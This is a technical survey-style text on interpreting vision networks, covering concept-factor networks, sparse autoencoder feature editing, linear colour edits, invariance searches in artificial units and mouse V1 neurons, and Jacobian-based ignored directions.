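The interpretation network, e, uses the same kind of coupling blocks as the INN that samples ignored variation. Its output is as long as its input and is split into factors. Each concept factor e₁, e₂ and so on carries one named concept, and a residual factor e₀ carries everything else. Because e is invertible, the factors together contain exactly the information in the original vector.

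A user defines a concept by supplying pairs of images that share it. For smiling, both people in a pair smile or neither does. To define roundness, Esser and colleagues instead made one sketch with round curves and another with angular ones, then used a style-transfer program to redraw every training image in both styles. The two versions of each image differ in roundness and share everything else, so the factors swap roles in the loss.

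Some concepts need more numbers than others. Esser and colleagues estimate each factor's size from how strongly the components of the representation correlate between the two images of a pair. They tested this on handwritten digits in random colours, using two networks with 64-number representations. The digit factor got 12 numbers and the colour factor 19 in an autoencoder, compared with 22 and 11 in a classifier trained to name the digit. This suggests that the classifier keeps less information about colour.

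### The loss for two smiling faces

Take two photographs, a and b, of different people who are both smiling. Apart from a constant, their loss is

½ Σ_all (eᵃ)² + ½ Σ_other (eᵇ)² + ½ Σ_smile (eᵇ − ρeᵃ)² / (1 − ρ²) − log|det Jᵃ| − log|det Jᵇ|.

The first sum pulls every component of face a towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The second does the same for face b, but leaves out the smile factor. This second sum doesn't involve face a, so the model treats b's glasses, gender, age and residual as unrelated to a's.

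The third sum covers only the smile factor and predicts b's value from a's. Rombach and colleagues set the correlation ρ to 0.9 in their follow-up work on invariances. If a's smile factor is a single number equal to 1, the prediction for b is 0.9. A value of 0.8 for b then adds only 0.026 to the loss, while −0.8 adds 7.6. In any other factor, either value would add 0.32.

The last two terms contain the determinants of e's Jacobian at the two images. As in the sampling INN, they stop the network from shrinking every factor to zero, which would be an easy way to make the smile factors agree.

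The second sum allows the glasses factor to agree across the pair. The concepts stay separate because the loss is lower when shared information is stored in the smile factor. If a component has a correlation of 0.9 across smiling pairs, moving it from another factor into the smile factor lowers the average loss by −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83. Moving in an uncorrelated component raises the loss by at least as much. One network learns all the factors together, and its training loss adds up the losses from the pairs for every concept.

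### Replacing one factor

In the 2020 method of Esser and colleagues, an invertible map e translates the representation of the network under study into factors that correspond to human concepts. After an edit to these factors, the inverse of e gives a changed representation that can go directly into the network's remaining layers, without generating an image. Esser and colleagues tested the digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate, by varying one factor at random while holding the others fixed. The classifier's outputs hardly changed with the colour factor but changed a great deal with the digit factor. In a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces, the outputs were insensitive to greyness but sensitive to roundness.

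A concept that the network has discarded can't appear in a translation of its representation. Rombach and colleagues therefore translate an autoencoder's code z̄, which should contain what the network keeps as well as what it ignores. To test whether a face recogniser responds to glasses, they encode a photograph x, translate the code, replace the glasses factor with one from another photograph, and reverse the steps:

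z̄ = E(x) → e(z̄) → swap e_glasses → z̄* = e⁻¹(…) → x* = D(z̄*) → Φ(x*).

If the code were the pair of units above, (3, 1), the factors would be s = 2 and g = 1. Replacing g with −1, the value from a photograph without glasses, gives the code (1, 3), so editing one concept changes both entries.

The last step passes the edited image through the network under study. This tests the network more directly than sampling from z does, because it measures the network's response to an actual image and doesn't rely on a generator to extract what z contains.

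### What a digit classifier learns to ignore

Rombach and colleagues also used e to follow SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, as it trained on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with random, independent foreground and background colours. Only the digit matters for the task, so the network would ideally learn to ignore both colours. They defined factors for the digit, the foreground colour and the background colour, and examined a late layer at 20 points between the start of training and step 40,000.

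At each point they trained a new sampling INN and used it to produce codes for random values of v. They translated these codes into factors and measured how much of each factor's variance came from z.

Before training, z mostly contained the background colour, which fills most of the pixels, and some of the foreground colour. At step 4,000, z explained 38.44% of the variance in the background factor and 2.57% in the digit factor. These shares changed sharply between steps 10,000 and 15,000, and by step 36,000 z explained 2.76% of the variance in the background factor and 36.08% in the digit factor. The digit's share rose along with the classifier's accuracy. The results suggest that the network dropped most of the colour information before its final layer, rather than keeping it for that layer to ignore.

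The low digit figure at step 4,000 is less informative. Even an untrained convolutional network usually preserves the outlines of a digit, so the sampling INN probably failed to extract a digit that z still contained. At the end of training, z could likewise still contain colour that the INN failed to extract.

In samples from step 36,000, the digit almost always stayed the same when v changed, so 36.08% does not mean that the network had learned only a third of what it needed. The digit factor probably also varies with handwriting, which would keep the percentage low even when z fixes the class. The figures are better for comparing stages of training than for measuring how much the network has learned.

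### FaceNet's response to gender and glasses

For faces, Rombach and colleagues used the CelebA collection, whose labels gave them pairs for hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smiling. They replaced one factor at a time with that of a random photograph that differed in the concept, then measured how far the edit moved FaceNet's embedding:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x*)‖.

On average across the test photographs, changing gender or glasses moved FaceNet's representation the most. A face recogniser should respond to gender, since photographs that differ in gender normally show different people, but it shouldn't respond much to glasses. Samples from FaceNet's representations had already shown that they contain information about glasses. This experiment shows that glasses also affect the distances FaceNet uses to compare faces.

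Rombach and colleagues infer that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put on glasses. That depends on how the average shift in FaceNet's representation compares with the usual distance between two people, because even a large shift is harmless if different people are much farther apart. The autoencoder may also contribute to the shift, because its reconstruction might look like a slightly different person even without an edit. Measuring the distance from the original image to its unedited reconstruction, D(E(x)), would separate this effect from the effect of the glasses.

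The concepts are also harder to compare than they seem, because the gender edits changed hair length in all the additional examples. Some of FaceNet's apparent sensitivity to gender could be sensitivity to hair.

### Correlated labels and unnamed concepts

Such side effects arise because the photographs don't vary one concept at a time. For example, Esser and colleagues made faces more bearded by moving along the average difference between bearded and beardless people. In three of the four examples, the person's gender changed as well, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in CelebA.

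Training on pairs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose half the people in a collection of photographs are men, 40% of the men have beards and none of the women do. If we pick a photograph at random and pair it with another that has the same beard label, the two people have the same gender 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random pairs. The loss is therefore lower when the beard factor carries some information about gender. Choosing more beardless pairs of opposite genders could cancel the extra agreement, but only for labelled attributes.

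Rombach and colleagues see an advantage in some of these side effects. Their beard edits left women's faces unchanged, and edits towards old age produced thin, white hair. They suggest that the network learned the correct causal structure, in which gender affects beards, not the reverse. But the training pairs show only which attributes occur together, which doesn't establish a causal direction. The decoder may also be unable to draw a bearded woman because its training data contained almost none.

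They compared their edits with those of StarGAN, an image editor that makes more local changes, and their own images scored as more realistic on the FID measure. Changing a person's hair along with their gender is sensible in photo editing, but it makes the result of a FaceNet test ambiguous.

Concepts that nobody named go into the residual. For the CelebA network, these include pose, lighting, background and anything else outside the six labels, so the FaceNet experiment can't reveal sensitivity to any of them. Editing a named factor should, however, leave them unchanged. When Esser and colleagues kept the residual of one animal photograph and swapped in the species factor from another, the new animal looked in the same direction as the original. Swapping the residual while keeping the six named factors would show how much FaceNet responds to all the unnamed concepts together, but not which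 ones it responds to.

### Changing colour with a single matrix

Some edits may not need an INN. Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their decoders for SigLIP and SigLIP2 to show what happens when a matrix changes the features. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels of each, and encoded both versions. They then looked for one matrix Q that turned the original features f into the features of the swapped image at every patch:

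f* ≈ Qf.

This is the equivariance equation of Lenc and Vedaldi, with Q as the map for a change of colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues required Q to be orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, and to be its own inverse, since swapping the channels twice restores the image. Finding the best orthogonal matrix is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a closed-form solution. They adjusted this solution to make it self-inverse.

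On photographs not used to fit Q or train the decoder, the pictures decoded from the changed features closely resembled those decoded from real swapped images. For a single pixel, the swap preserves green and the sum of red and blue, and reverses the sign of red minus blue. We would therefore expect Q to preserve some directions and reverse others, giving eigenvalues of 1 and −1. A matrix fitted without either constraint also had eigenvalues close to these values, so the constraints didn't create the pattern.

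The decoder was trained only on ordinary photographs. If it were filling in colours based on its training data, it would tend to restore the usual ones, so the strange colours in the swapped pictures are fairly good evidence that the colours came from the features.

Another matrix reduced the blue channel to 90% of its strength, and applying it repeatedly removed more blue, as it should. A third converted the features of greyscale photographs into features that decoded to colour images. It worked best on things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky, where what the decoder learned in training could help produce the right colour. The pictures show that the features identify grass well enough to make it green, but they don't reveal a particular car's original colour, because the greyscale photograph doesn't contain it.

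The evidence for these results is mainly how the pictures look. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) measured colour in the features themselves by rendering objects in every hue around the colour circle. Each component of the features repeats after a full turn, so it can be written as a sum of waves. The first two harmonics, cos h and sin h for a hue angle h, and cos 2h and sin 2h, together accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation. The planes containing these waves were almost the same for objects of different shapes, although the waves differed in size.

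If the features consisted only of these four waves, one matrix could change the hue by an angle Δ. It would rotate the first pair by Δ and the second by 2Δ. But a matrix can fail even when the features specify the hue exactly, so the failure of a linear edit doesn't prove that a network has lost the information. Sun gives the example (cos h, sin h, cos 2h). Rotating the hue requires sin 2h, which equals 2 sin h cos h, so it isn't a linear function of the three numbers.

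In real features, Sun found that a single linear map for all starting colours did poorly, while maps that depended on the current hue worked much better. This seems to conflict with the clean colour swaps in SigLIP2, but the studies used different encoders and colour changes. They also judged success by different standards, and a picture can look right even when the features behind it are inaccurate. Sun warns that feature scores can mislead too, since a random orthogonal matrix could beat a correctly fitted one on a geometric score while ruining the output of later layers.

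Most of the structure also seems to come from the input and the architecture. An untrained network scored 0.976 for how well its features preserve the circular pattern, while a trained one scored 0.868. A tidy colour direction is therefore weak evidence that a network learned to be sensitive to colour through training.

### Concepts without labels

All these edits require someone to choose the concept first. Esser and colleagues also trained e without pairs, using only the loss that makes its output Gaussian. This turned autoencoders into good image generators for their time, but this training doesn't reveal which directions are meaningful.

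The reason is that a standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle. For any rotation R,

‖R e(z)‖² = ‖e(z)‖² and |det R| = 1,

so e and its rotated version have exactly the same loss. If s and g are independent Gaussian factors for smiling and glasses, (s + g)/√2 and (s − g)/√2 are independent Gaussian factors too, and they mix the two concepts just as the units in the first example did. Pairs of smiling faces break the tie, because s agrees across a pair more strongly than either mixture does.

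A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the tie with a different assumption, that each image or patch involves only a few concepts from a large dictionary. It approximates a vector of activations h as

h ≈ b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …,

where most of the coefficients c are zero. Each direction w is called a feature, and there are usually many more features than entries in h.

Sparsity doesn't fully determine which features an SAE learns. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on the same layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared how the encoder's output changed. A pair passed if the second change differed from the first by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder,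 layer and dictionary size, and none did when Li shuffled the matches. Many features are reproducible, but a single SAE doesn't show which ones.

Users may also fail to find the concept they want. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP. Their automatic naming method matched features to 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but to only 55% to 73% of two larger lists related to ImageNet, the collection they had trained the SAE on.

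They also tested whether each feature could steer a model that uses CLIP's output. About 39% of features were above average in how well they matched a named concept, 44% in how well they produced it, and 19% in both. We would expect 17% to be above average in both if the two measures were unrelated, so a feature that clearly responds to a concept is only slightly more likely than others to produce it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that 10% to 15% of both CLIP's own units and its SAE features were steerable, but the SAE offered thousands more steerable features than CLIP had steerable units.

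Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the weaker features with units trained on concepts from a user's list. They used the image generator UnCLIP to decode single features into pictures, and compared each picture with the photographs that most activate the feature. Replacing the weaker features raised the average similarity slightly, from 0.642 to 0.659, and the pictures from the new units were often less noisy.

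### Decoding sparse features

People usually interpret an SAE feature by looking at the images that activate it most. If all of them show birds with pale tails in flight, the feature could stand for the colour, the tail or the flying. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change the feature and decode the result. Their method, RecSAEI, multiplies the feature's coefficient c by a number γ at the patches where it is most active:

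h′ = h + (γ − 1)c w.

With c = 5, setting γ to 0 subtracts 5w and removes the feature, and setting it to 4 adds 15w. The formula changes the original activations, not the SAE's approximation of them, so the SAE's other errors don't affect the picture. The changed patches then pass through the encoder's last layer and a trained decoder. For the bird feature, a higher γ made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents the tail's colour.

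To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset. For each feature, they found five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but activated it very differently. They gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence and asked it which photograph in each pair activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features of DINOv3.

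| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that activate the feature most | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus images that activate it least | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus decoded edits | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The edits helped on the three specialised collections but not on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, they helped on all four, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. These gains are fairly consistent but much smaller than those from adding low-activation images, which requires no decoder.

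When Gu and colleagues passed the edited pictures back through the encoder and SAE, the chosen feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In the rest, the visible change may have little to do with the feature, which could explain why the edits don't help more.

Editing worked better for features of the CLS token. The decoder can't use that token, so each edit jointly changed the patch features that most influence it. The target CLS feature then moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases. When the edit combined enough patch features, the target also usually moved more than the average of the other CLS features. But an average can hide one unrelated feature that moves a lot, so this doesn't guarantee that the edit changed only one concept.

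Decoded edits can still correct a misleading feature name. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* used them to study a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. It changed one feature of a public SAE at a time, decoded the picture and classified it again. It then ranked the features by how often this reversed the decision, counting only edits that had also moved the intended feature. An automatic method had named one of the top features "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that the feature responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails elsewhere in the image. Editing another feature, named "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the classification to change.

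## Finding the range of images that a single unit treats alike

Researchers usually infer what a unit responds to from the images that activate it most, but these images show little about what it ignores. Researchers can pick them from a collection of photographs or create one by activation maximisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, a(x), until it reaches the unit's most exciting image.

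Increasing an image's intensity often raises the activation, so the search usually fixes the image's contrast or norm. It also needs an image prior, because without one the results tend to fill with repetitive patterns and fine noise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists the common choices of prior, including blurring and total variation. Some methods search through the codes of an image generator instead, but the generator may then supply some of the detail.

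### Why one image is not enough

Take the first unit of the three-pixel network, a(x) = x₁ + x₂, and give every image a norm of 5. The most exciting image is (3.54, 3.54, 0), with an activation of 7.07, and every successful search will find it. The third pixel doesn't affect the activation, but the search sets it to zero because any brightness there would leave less norm for the first two. If we accept an activation of 6, about 85% of the maximum, then (3, 3, 2.65), (4, 2, 2.24) and (2, 4, 2.24) all qualify. Together, these images show that the activation doesn't depend on the third pixel or on the difference between the first two.

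The classic biological example comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing in mammals. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two kinds of V1 cell that respond to stripes of a particular angle and width. A simple cell responds only when the stripes are also in a particular position, called their phase, while a complex cell responds at any phase. A standard model of the complex cell adds the squared responses of two filters whose phases differ by a quarter of a cycle. For stripes at phase φ, this gives cos²φ + sin²φ, which is always 1.

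Real cells are less regular. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) modelled a complex cell that combines several slightly uneven simple cells. Its response stayed above 80% of the maximum at every phase, but it peaked at one phase, and four of six activation maximisation searches ended there. Activation maximisation therefore produces a single striped patch for this cell, as it does for a simple cell, and doesn't show the main difference between them, which is the complex cell's tolerance to changes in phase.

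### Pushing the images apart

Cadena and colleagues search for a batch of images, I₁ to Iₙ, at the same time. They maximise

Σ a(Iᵢ) + α Σ log P(Iᵢ) + λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ).

The first term rewards activation. The second term uses a model of natural images as the prior, and P is the image's probability under that model. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the activations of the layer before the unit.

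The average distance would work less well than the minimum. Suppose six images lie on a circle of phases with radius 1. Their pairwise squared distances add up to 36 whether they form two groups of three at opposite points or are evenly spaced, so the average squared distance doesn't favour filling the gaps. The minimum distance is 0 for the two groups and 1 for the evenly spaced images.

A larger λ gives more varied images, but they activate the unit less. Cadena and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the largest that kept the average activation above a threshold. They set the threshold by inspecting the results, choosing 80% of the maximum for the model cell and 90% for units in trained networks.

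In one early layer of VGG-19, adding the diversity term at least doubled the minimum distance between images for all 256 units, and increased it a hundredfold for some. The largest ratios may partly reflect how similar the images were without the term. Units in a network with random weights gained much less, so training must have produced most of the tolerance. Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture anywhere it appeared, while others responded only to a shape in a fixed place but tolerated small deformations. ResNet-50 had hardly any such texture units in comparable layers, although it learned the same task.

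### Testing varied images on living neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues applied a similar method to mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). On the first day they recorded thousands of V1 neurons while each mouse viewed 5,100 photographs. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response and used the networks to create new images. They then showed these images to the same mouse and recorded from the same neurons.

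For each neuron they made 20 varied images by minimising

average of max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i and r* the predicted response to the most exciting image. The first term is zero once an image reaches 85% of r*, so a stronger response earns nothing more. They measured the distance d in pixels and again kept the largest λ that met the threshold.

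Images that must keep at least 85% of a unit's response can still vary somewhat, even if the unit has no invariance. A simple cell keeps about 85% of its response when its preferred stripes shift by 32 degrees of phase, since cos 32° is 0.85. Ding and colleagues therefore scored diversity on a scale where an idealised simple cell gets 0 and an idealised complex cell gets 1. Mouse neurons covered the whole range.

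Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. Two sets of control images were at least as close to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, as the varied images were. Random changes to the most exciting image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural image patches produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated the changes in the varied images better than other changes of similar or smaller size.

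Many neurons had a receptive field (the part of the image that affects the neuron) with two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building images from it. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images built by treating the whole receptive field as texture.

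These ranges extend well beyond the images the neurons would usually receive. The model predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million natural image patches would reach the 85% threshold, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches. The patches that reached it looked like the synthetic images but varied less.

### Learning a continuous family

A batch of 20 images leaves gaps, and blending two of the images may not fill the gap between them. For example, an equal blend of two striped patches half a cycle apart is plain grey, which would hardly excite a complex cell. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) instead train a small coordinate network that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness. An extra input, z, selects the image, so changing z smoothly produces a continuous family of images, I(z).

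Training maximises the average, over many values zᵢ, of

a(I(zᵢ))/a* + λ log(Nᵢ/Fᵢ),

where a* is the activation for the most exciting image. Nᵢ is the average of exp(s/τ) over images with nearby values of z, where s is their cosine similarity to I(zᵢ) and τ is a constant. Fᵢ is the same average for distant values of z. The objective therefore rewards images that excite the neuron, resemble their neighbours and differ from the rest of the family.

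The user has to choose the shape of z in advance. A circular z recovered every phase of a simulated complex cell, while a z on a line recovered only some of them, because the objective pushes the two ends of the line apart, which discourages a full circle. For a neuron that tolerated every phase but only 90 degrees of rotation, two circular inputs either covered the rotations twice or introduced sudden jumps. A gap or jump in the family may therefore come from the choice of z rather than the neuron. An unnecessary input was less of a problem, since the network learned to ignore it.

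Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, use these families to compare neurons. They learn a one-dimensional family for one neuron, freeze it, and look for the shift, rotation, scaling and shear A that makes it excite a second neuron most:

maximise over A: average of b(I_A(zᵢ))/b*,

where b is the second neuron's activation, b* its maximum and I_A the transformed family. The result depends on the direction of the comparison. The striped patch that excites a simple cell will also excite a complex cell, but most of the complex cell's family will not excite the simple cell.

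They applied this to models of 100 neurons from the V1 of two macaques and found five groups. The two largest matched simple and complex cells. One of the smaller groups preferred textures like a checkerboard and tolerated local changes to them.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

All these methods use gradients, so they need a neuron model that they can differentiate. Tausani and colleagues developed Stretch-and-Squeeze, which needs only the activations that each image produces. Starting from a reference image x*, usually the unit's most exciting image, it minimises two quantities:

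stretch: −‖Φₖ(x) − Φₖ(x*)‖

squeeze: |a(x) − a(x*)|

The stretch objective moves the image away from the reference, measured either at a chosen layer k or in pixels. The squeeze objective keeps the activation of a later unit close to its original value.

The algorithm ranks images by Pareto fronts because adding the two objectives together would require choosing a weight for each. Suppose image A lies 200 from the reference and loses 20% of the activation, B lies 250 away and loses 35%, and C lies 180 away and loses 30%. A is better than C on both measures, so C goes into a lower front. A and B share the top front because each is better than the other on one measure. Within a front, the image with the activation closest to the reference's comes first, so A ranks above B.

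The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. The algorithm draws 50 codes of 4,096 numbers each from a Gaussian distribution, and a pretrained generator by Dosovitskiy and Brox turns each code into an image. CMA-ES then ranks the images and uses the best 30% to update the distribution's centre and shape. It repeats this for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if at least 90% of the current images excite the unit as much as the most effective of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A full run takes about two minutes on one computer.

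Both objectives are necessary. With squeeze alone, the images excited the unit but were no farther from the reference than the random starting images. With stretch alone, they moved away from the reference, but the unit's activation stayed near its low starting level.

### Whether a 34% drop counts as invariance

The main experiment used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, each of which responds to one ImageNet category. Tausani and colleagues made ten images per unit by stretching the pixels. On average, activation was 34% lower than for the most exciting image.

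That drop is large compared with those allowed in the earlier methods. Cadena and colleagues allowed 10% in trained networks, and Ding and colleagues allowed 15%. The size of the drop also depends partly on which image is chosen, because each run ends with a front of images that make different compromises, and Tausani and colleagues analysed one of them.

However, the most exciting image is an extreme reference, because the search designs it to exceed ordinary responses. In 37% of the runs, the images reached the level of the best ImageNet photograph and the search stopped early. In the rest, they averaged 85% of that level. When the references were photographs, the new images moved far from them and kept about the same activation. This is better evidence of invariance than the 34% result, though it comes from only 12 units.

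When the search was reversed to change the activation while staying close to the reference, it eliminated the response (a drop of 111%) at an average pixel distance of 72. The images that kept two thirds of the activation were almost four times as far away, at 271. Like the mouse neurons, these units tolerated some directions of change much better than others.

Rotating, shifting or rescaling the most exciting image moved it less far than Stretch-and-Squeeze did and, at the extremes, reduced activation much more. This comparison favours Stretch-and-Squeeze, which alone optimises the two quantities being compared. It also doesn't show that the unit responds equally to the new images. "Tolerance" would describe the 34% result more accurately than "invariance".

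Keeping one output unit active also doesn't guarantee that the network gives the image the same label. The search doesn't constrain the other 999 output units, so one of them could become more active than the chosen unit.

### What changes with the stretched layer

Tausani and colleagues repeated the search while stretching a middle layer and a late layer of the same network. Stretching the pixels mainly changed luminance and contrast. Stretching the middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching the late layer changed the object's pose or added more objects. These labels are rough, but a classifier using a few tens of summary components of the pixels correctly identified which of the three had been stretched more than 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

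The pixel result follows partly from the distance measure. A 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most 388 apart. A distance of 271 means a typical difference of 70% of the full brightness range, which is possible only if many light areas turn dark or dark areas turn light. The images therefore show a change that the unit tolerates and that is also large by this measure. A unit may tolerate small rotations just as well, but they would produce a smaller distance.

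For one output unit, which responds to chickadees, Tausani and colleagues made 500 images per layer and estimated how many independent directions they varied in. Using a method that allows for curved sets, they found between 10 and 30 directions, with the most in the middle layer. The one- or two-dimensional families that worked for V1 would therefore cover only a small part of the variation this unit is invariant to.

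### What people and other networks recognise

Tausani and colleagues tested whether the stretched images still looked like the right object. They started from ten photographs in each of 12 categories and stretched each one at the three layers, in both the robust ResNet-50 and a standard one. Twenty-five people saw an image for a twentieth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and chose one of the 12 categories. The participants also classified the original photographs and the units' most exciting images.

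Adversarial training may have brought the network less close to human vision than its most exciting images suggest. People recognised those images about as well as the photographs, but how well they recognised the stretched images depended on which layer was stretched. For the robust network, recognition was best after stretching the pixels and worst after stretching the late layer. For the standard network, it was best after stretching the late layer, with no clear difference between the pixels and the middle layer. The robust network's images were easier to recognise overall, but the gap was smaller for deeper layers.

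The table gives the average accuracy on the same test for six other network architectures, each in a standard and a robust version. Random guessing would score 8.3%.

| Source of the images | Stretched layer | Standard observers | Robust observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Pixels | 39.7% | 22.4% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Middle | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Late | 77.9% | 63.6% |
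| Robust ResNet-50 | Pixels | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Middle | 72.2% | 85.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Late | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The standard network's rise is large with both kinds of observer, while the robust network's fall is smaller and happens entirely between the pixels and the middle layer. The two trends cross only with standard observers, and the late-layer difference of about 6 points with those observers is within the reported error.

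Part of the rise may come from searches succeeding more often at later layers. In the experiments with 77 units, 87% of the standard network's pixel searches failed to excite the unit as much as the best photograph did, compared with 6% of its late-layer searches. An image that excites the "cup" unit less may look less like a cup. This can't explain the results for the robust network, whose searches also succeeded more often with depth even though people recognised the images less.

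The pattern doesn't hold for every network. The robust ResNet-50 was trained against changes of limited total size. When another version was trained against changes limited at each pixel, observers with the same kind of training recognised its images equally well or better as depth increased. In vision transformers, images from middle and late layers were about equally recognisable, and both were easier to recognise than those from pixels. These results therefore don't support the general conclusion that adversarial training makes deep invariances less human-like.

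### Searching with and without a model of the neuron

Stretch-and-Squeeze only requires showing images and recording the responses, which an experimenter can do with a living brain, whereas backpropagating through one is impossible. Stretching the representation at an earlier stage of the brain would also require recordings from that stage, where electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons. Tausani and colleagues simulated this limit by measuring distance with only 100 of the 200,704 units in the middle layer, and the resulting images were similar to those obtained with all the units.

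Stretch-and-Squeeze has not yet been tried on living neurons, whose responses are noisy and whose recordings are short. A full search uses 500 rounds of 50 images, 25,000 in total. In the mouse experiment, each image and the pause after it took 0.8 to 1 second. At that speed, a search would take about six hours for one neuron, without repeating any image to average out noise. Ding and colleagues fitted a model of thousands of neurons at once with 6,000 presentations. To be practical, Stretch-and-Squeeze would need to use far fewer rounds or run searches for several neurons in parallel.

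A fitted model saves time but adds its own errors. The mouse models predicted responses to new photographs with a median correlation of 0.71, after correcting for noise. The synthetic images are unlike most photographs, and a search for high predicted responses will also find images for which the model's prediction is too high. Ding and colleagues got similar images from a model with a different architecture, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one network. However, models fitted to the same recordings can share mistakes, so the living neurons' responses are more convincing evidence.

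Those responses confirm which images excite a neuron, but they do not show how the brain produces the response. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* that even models that fit visual systems very well are of limited use for understanding brain function, because they are black boxes.

The macaque results have weaker support than the mouse results. Bashiri and colleagues found that families learned from one model activated the same neurons in a second model 89% as strongly as families learned from the second model itself. But Bashiri and colleagues have not shown the images to the animals, and they say the groups could be artefacts of recording or of the way software assigns electrical spikes to neurons. The checkerboard group is therefore a prediction that still needs testing in living neurons.

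## Calculating ignored directions from the network itself

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate which small changes it ignores, without searching for images. The simplest case is a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a matrix A. Since A(x + v) = Ax + Av, a change v leaves the output the same whenever Av = 0. These changes make up the null space of A. For the three-pixel network, A has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0).

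A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs always has a nonzero null space. A linear map A from the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224-pixel colour image to 1,000 outputs ignores at least 149,528 independent directions. Moving any distance along one of these directions v leaves the output unchanged for every image x, because Av is zero regardless of x.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian J replaces A and changes from image to image. Suppose the three-pixel network multiplied its first two pixels instead of adding them, so that Φ(x) = (x₁x₂, x₃). At (2, 1, 5) the rows of J are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the ignored direction is (2, −1, 0). At (1, 2, 5), which has the same representation, the ignored direction is (1, −2, 0).

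Following such a direction in a straight line causes an error that grows with the square of the distance. Moving from (2, 1, 5) to (2.04, 0.98, 5) changes the product from 2 to 1.9992. A step ten times as long, to (2.4, 0.8, 5), changes it to 1.92, so the error is a hundred times as large.

### The pulled-back metric

The Jacobian also shows how strongly a network responds to the changes it doesn't ignore:

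‖Φ(x + v) − Φ(x)‖² ≈ ‖Jv‖² = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The matrix JᵀJ is the pulled-back metric, which measures a change to the image by how far it moves the representation. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the square root of each eigenvalue is how far the representation moves for a step of length 1 along its eigenvector. For the original three-pixel network, JᵀJ has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

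| Direction | Eigenvalue | Movement of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0 | 0 |

Each eigenvector has one value per pixel, so we can view it as a picture or add it to a photograph. In this example, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue brightens two neighbouring pixels together, and the one with the smallest brightens one pixel while darkening the other. A layer that averages neighbouring pixels would respond most to smooth changes and least to fine, alternating patterns. The pictures are harder to predict for trained networks.

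### Testing the extremes on people

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) used the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues to compare networks with human vision. If a layer resembles human vision, people should easily see a change along the first and hardly notice one along the second. Assuming noise of constant size in the representation, the smallest visible change along an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, people should therefore need a change ten times larger along the second eigenvector to see it.

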